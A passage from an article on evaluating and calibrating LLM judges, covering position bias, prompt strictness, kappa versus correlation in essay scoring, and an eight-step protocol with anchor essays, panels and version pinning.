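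The datasheet also covers differently worded responses of equal quality. The researchers built responses with a known number of required points, then had the judges compare versions that made the same points in different words. Llama picked a winner every time, but when the researchers reversed the order, it chose the same position in 97% of pairs, so its apparent preferences had almost nothing to do with the wording. Qwen2.5 14B picked a winner almost as often, but it chose the same response in both orders in 45% of pairs. Counting ties alone would have mostly missed this difference between the two judges.

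The researchers measured sensitivity by comparing responses that differed by one to five required points. They then told Qwen2.5 32B to declare a tie whenever the responses differed only in wording or style.

| Qwen2.5 32B | Original prompt | Stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a winner between equal responses | 26% | 0% |
| Picks the better response, one point apart | 94% | 50% |
| Picks the better response, five points apart | 100% | 100% |

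The stricter prompt removed the false preferences, but the judge then declared a tie in half of the cases with a small real difference. It never picked the worse response under either prompt. Usami and colleagues conclude that prompting changes how much evidence the judge needs before picking a winner, but not how well it can detect a difference.

That conclusion is much broader than its evidence, which comes from one judge, two prompts and artificial responses. But Kucia and colleagues' essay scores fit it surprisingly well. When Llama 3.1 70B was given a full rubric instead of a short prompt, kappa rose from .533 to .601 on ASAP 2.0 but fell from .566 to .412 on cohesion in ELLIPSE. Using the kappa formula from the severity section with the published biases and standard deviations, we can recover approximate correlations for the short prompt and the full rubric. They are .62 and .61 on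 ASAP 2.0, and .58 and .59 on cohesion. The full rubric changed the model's severity and the spread of its scores, but hardly changed how well it ranked the essays.

The gains from human-rated examples in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* suggest that examples may work differently from instructions. A developer who changes a prompt should check kappa and correlation separately, because a higher kappa may mean only that the new prompt has corrected the judge's severity.

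Usami and colleagues designed the datasheet for comparisons, so it doesn't include severity or halo. A datasheet for a judge that gives marks needs both. Yang and colleagues add some practical items, including the share of replies that the software could read and what it did with the rest. In their debate experiment, an unreadable first reply counted as a vote for response A. They had not recorded how often this happened, so they could not tell how much of the apparent benefit of debate was real.

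### A protocol for using a judge

1. Decide whether the use requires absolute marks. A pass mark or a trend does. For a ranking, check instead whether the judge's offset differs among the things it ranks, as GPT-5.2's did on MT-Bench.

2. Settle the rubric, the form of the marks and the model version before calibrating. On the same Brazilian essays, replacing five separate marks with one overall mark moved some judges' severity by more than half a standard deviation. If students will see separate marks, score each criterion in its own call, which roughly halved halo in Sunkavalli's test.

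3. Collect 30 to 100 anchor essays from the students the judge will mark. The average error in the audit fell by 29 points with 30 anchors and by only two more with 100. Use overlapping raters and check their severity, since the judge will inherit it.

4. Estimate a mean offset for each criterion, and use it only if the number of anchors exceeds $s^2/b^2$. Try a linear adjustment too, but check how far it narrows the spread of marks. In the audit, its advantage over the mean offset was too small to be certain.

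5. Test the correction on other human-marked essays and count wrongful fails and passes separately. Nova Lite still made the wrong decision on 26% of essays after calibration, so a person should make the final decision near the pass mark. How wide that zone should be depends on the errors in the test.

6. Spend any extra budget on different judges before repeated runs. Repeated verdicts had error correlations of .66 or more, while verdicts from different judges averaged .2 to .4. Compare the panel with its best member on labelled work, because the best member won clearly on two of Kohli's three sets. When only a model's average score matters, rotate the judges.

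7. Pin the version, save its scores on the anchors, and rescore them on a schedule and after every update. Twenty essays with three runs each were enough to detect shifts of 45 points or more on the Brazilian scale, while a 19-point shift took about 100. After a shift, calibrate again before combining old and new marks.

8. Publish the judge's severity, its error on held-out work and the exact prompt alongside any agreement statistic. For comparisons, add the results for identical responses and reversed order, which revealed that Llama 3.1 8B was choosing positions and not answers.
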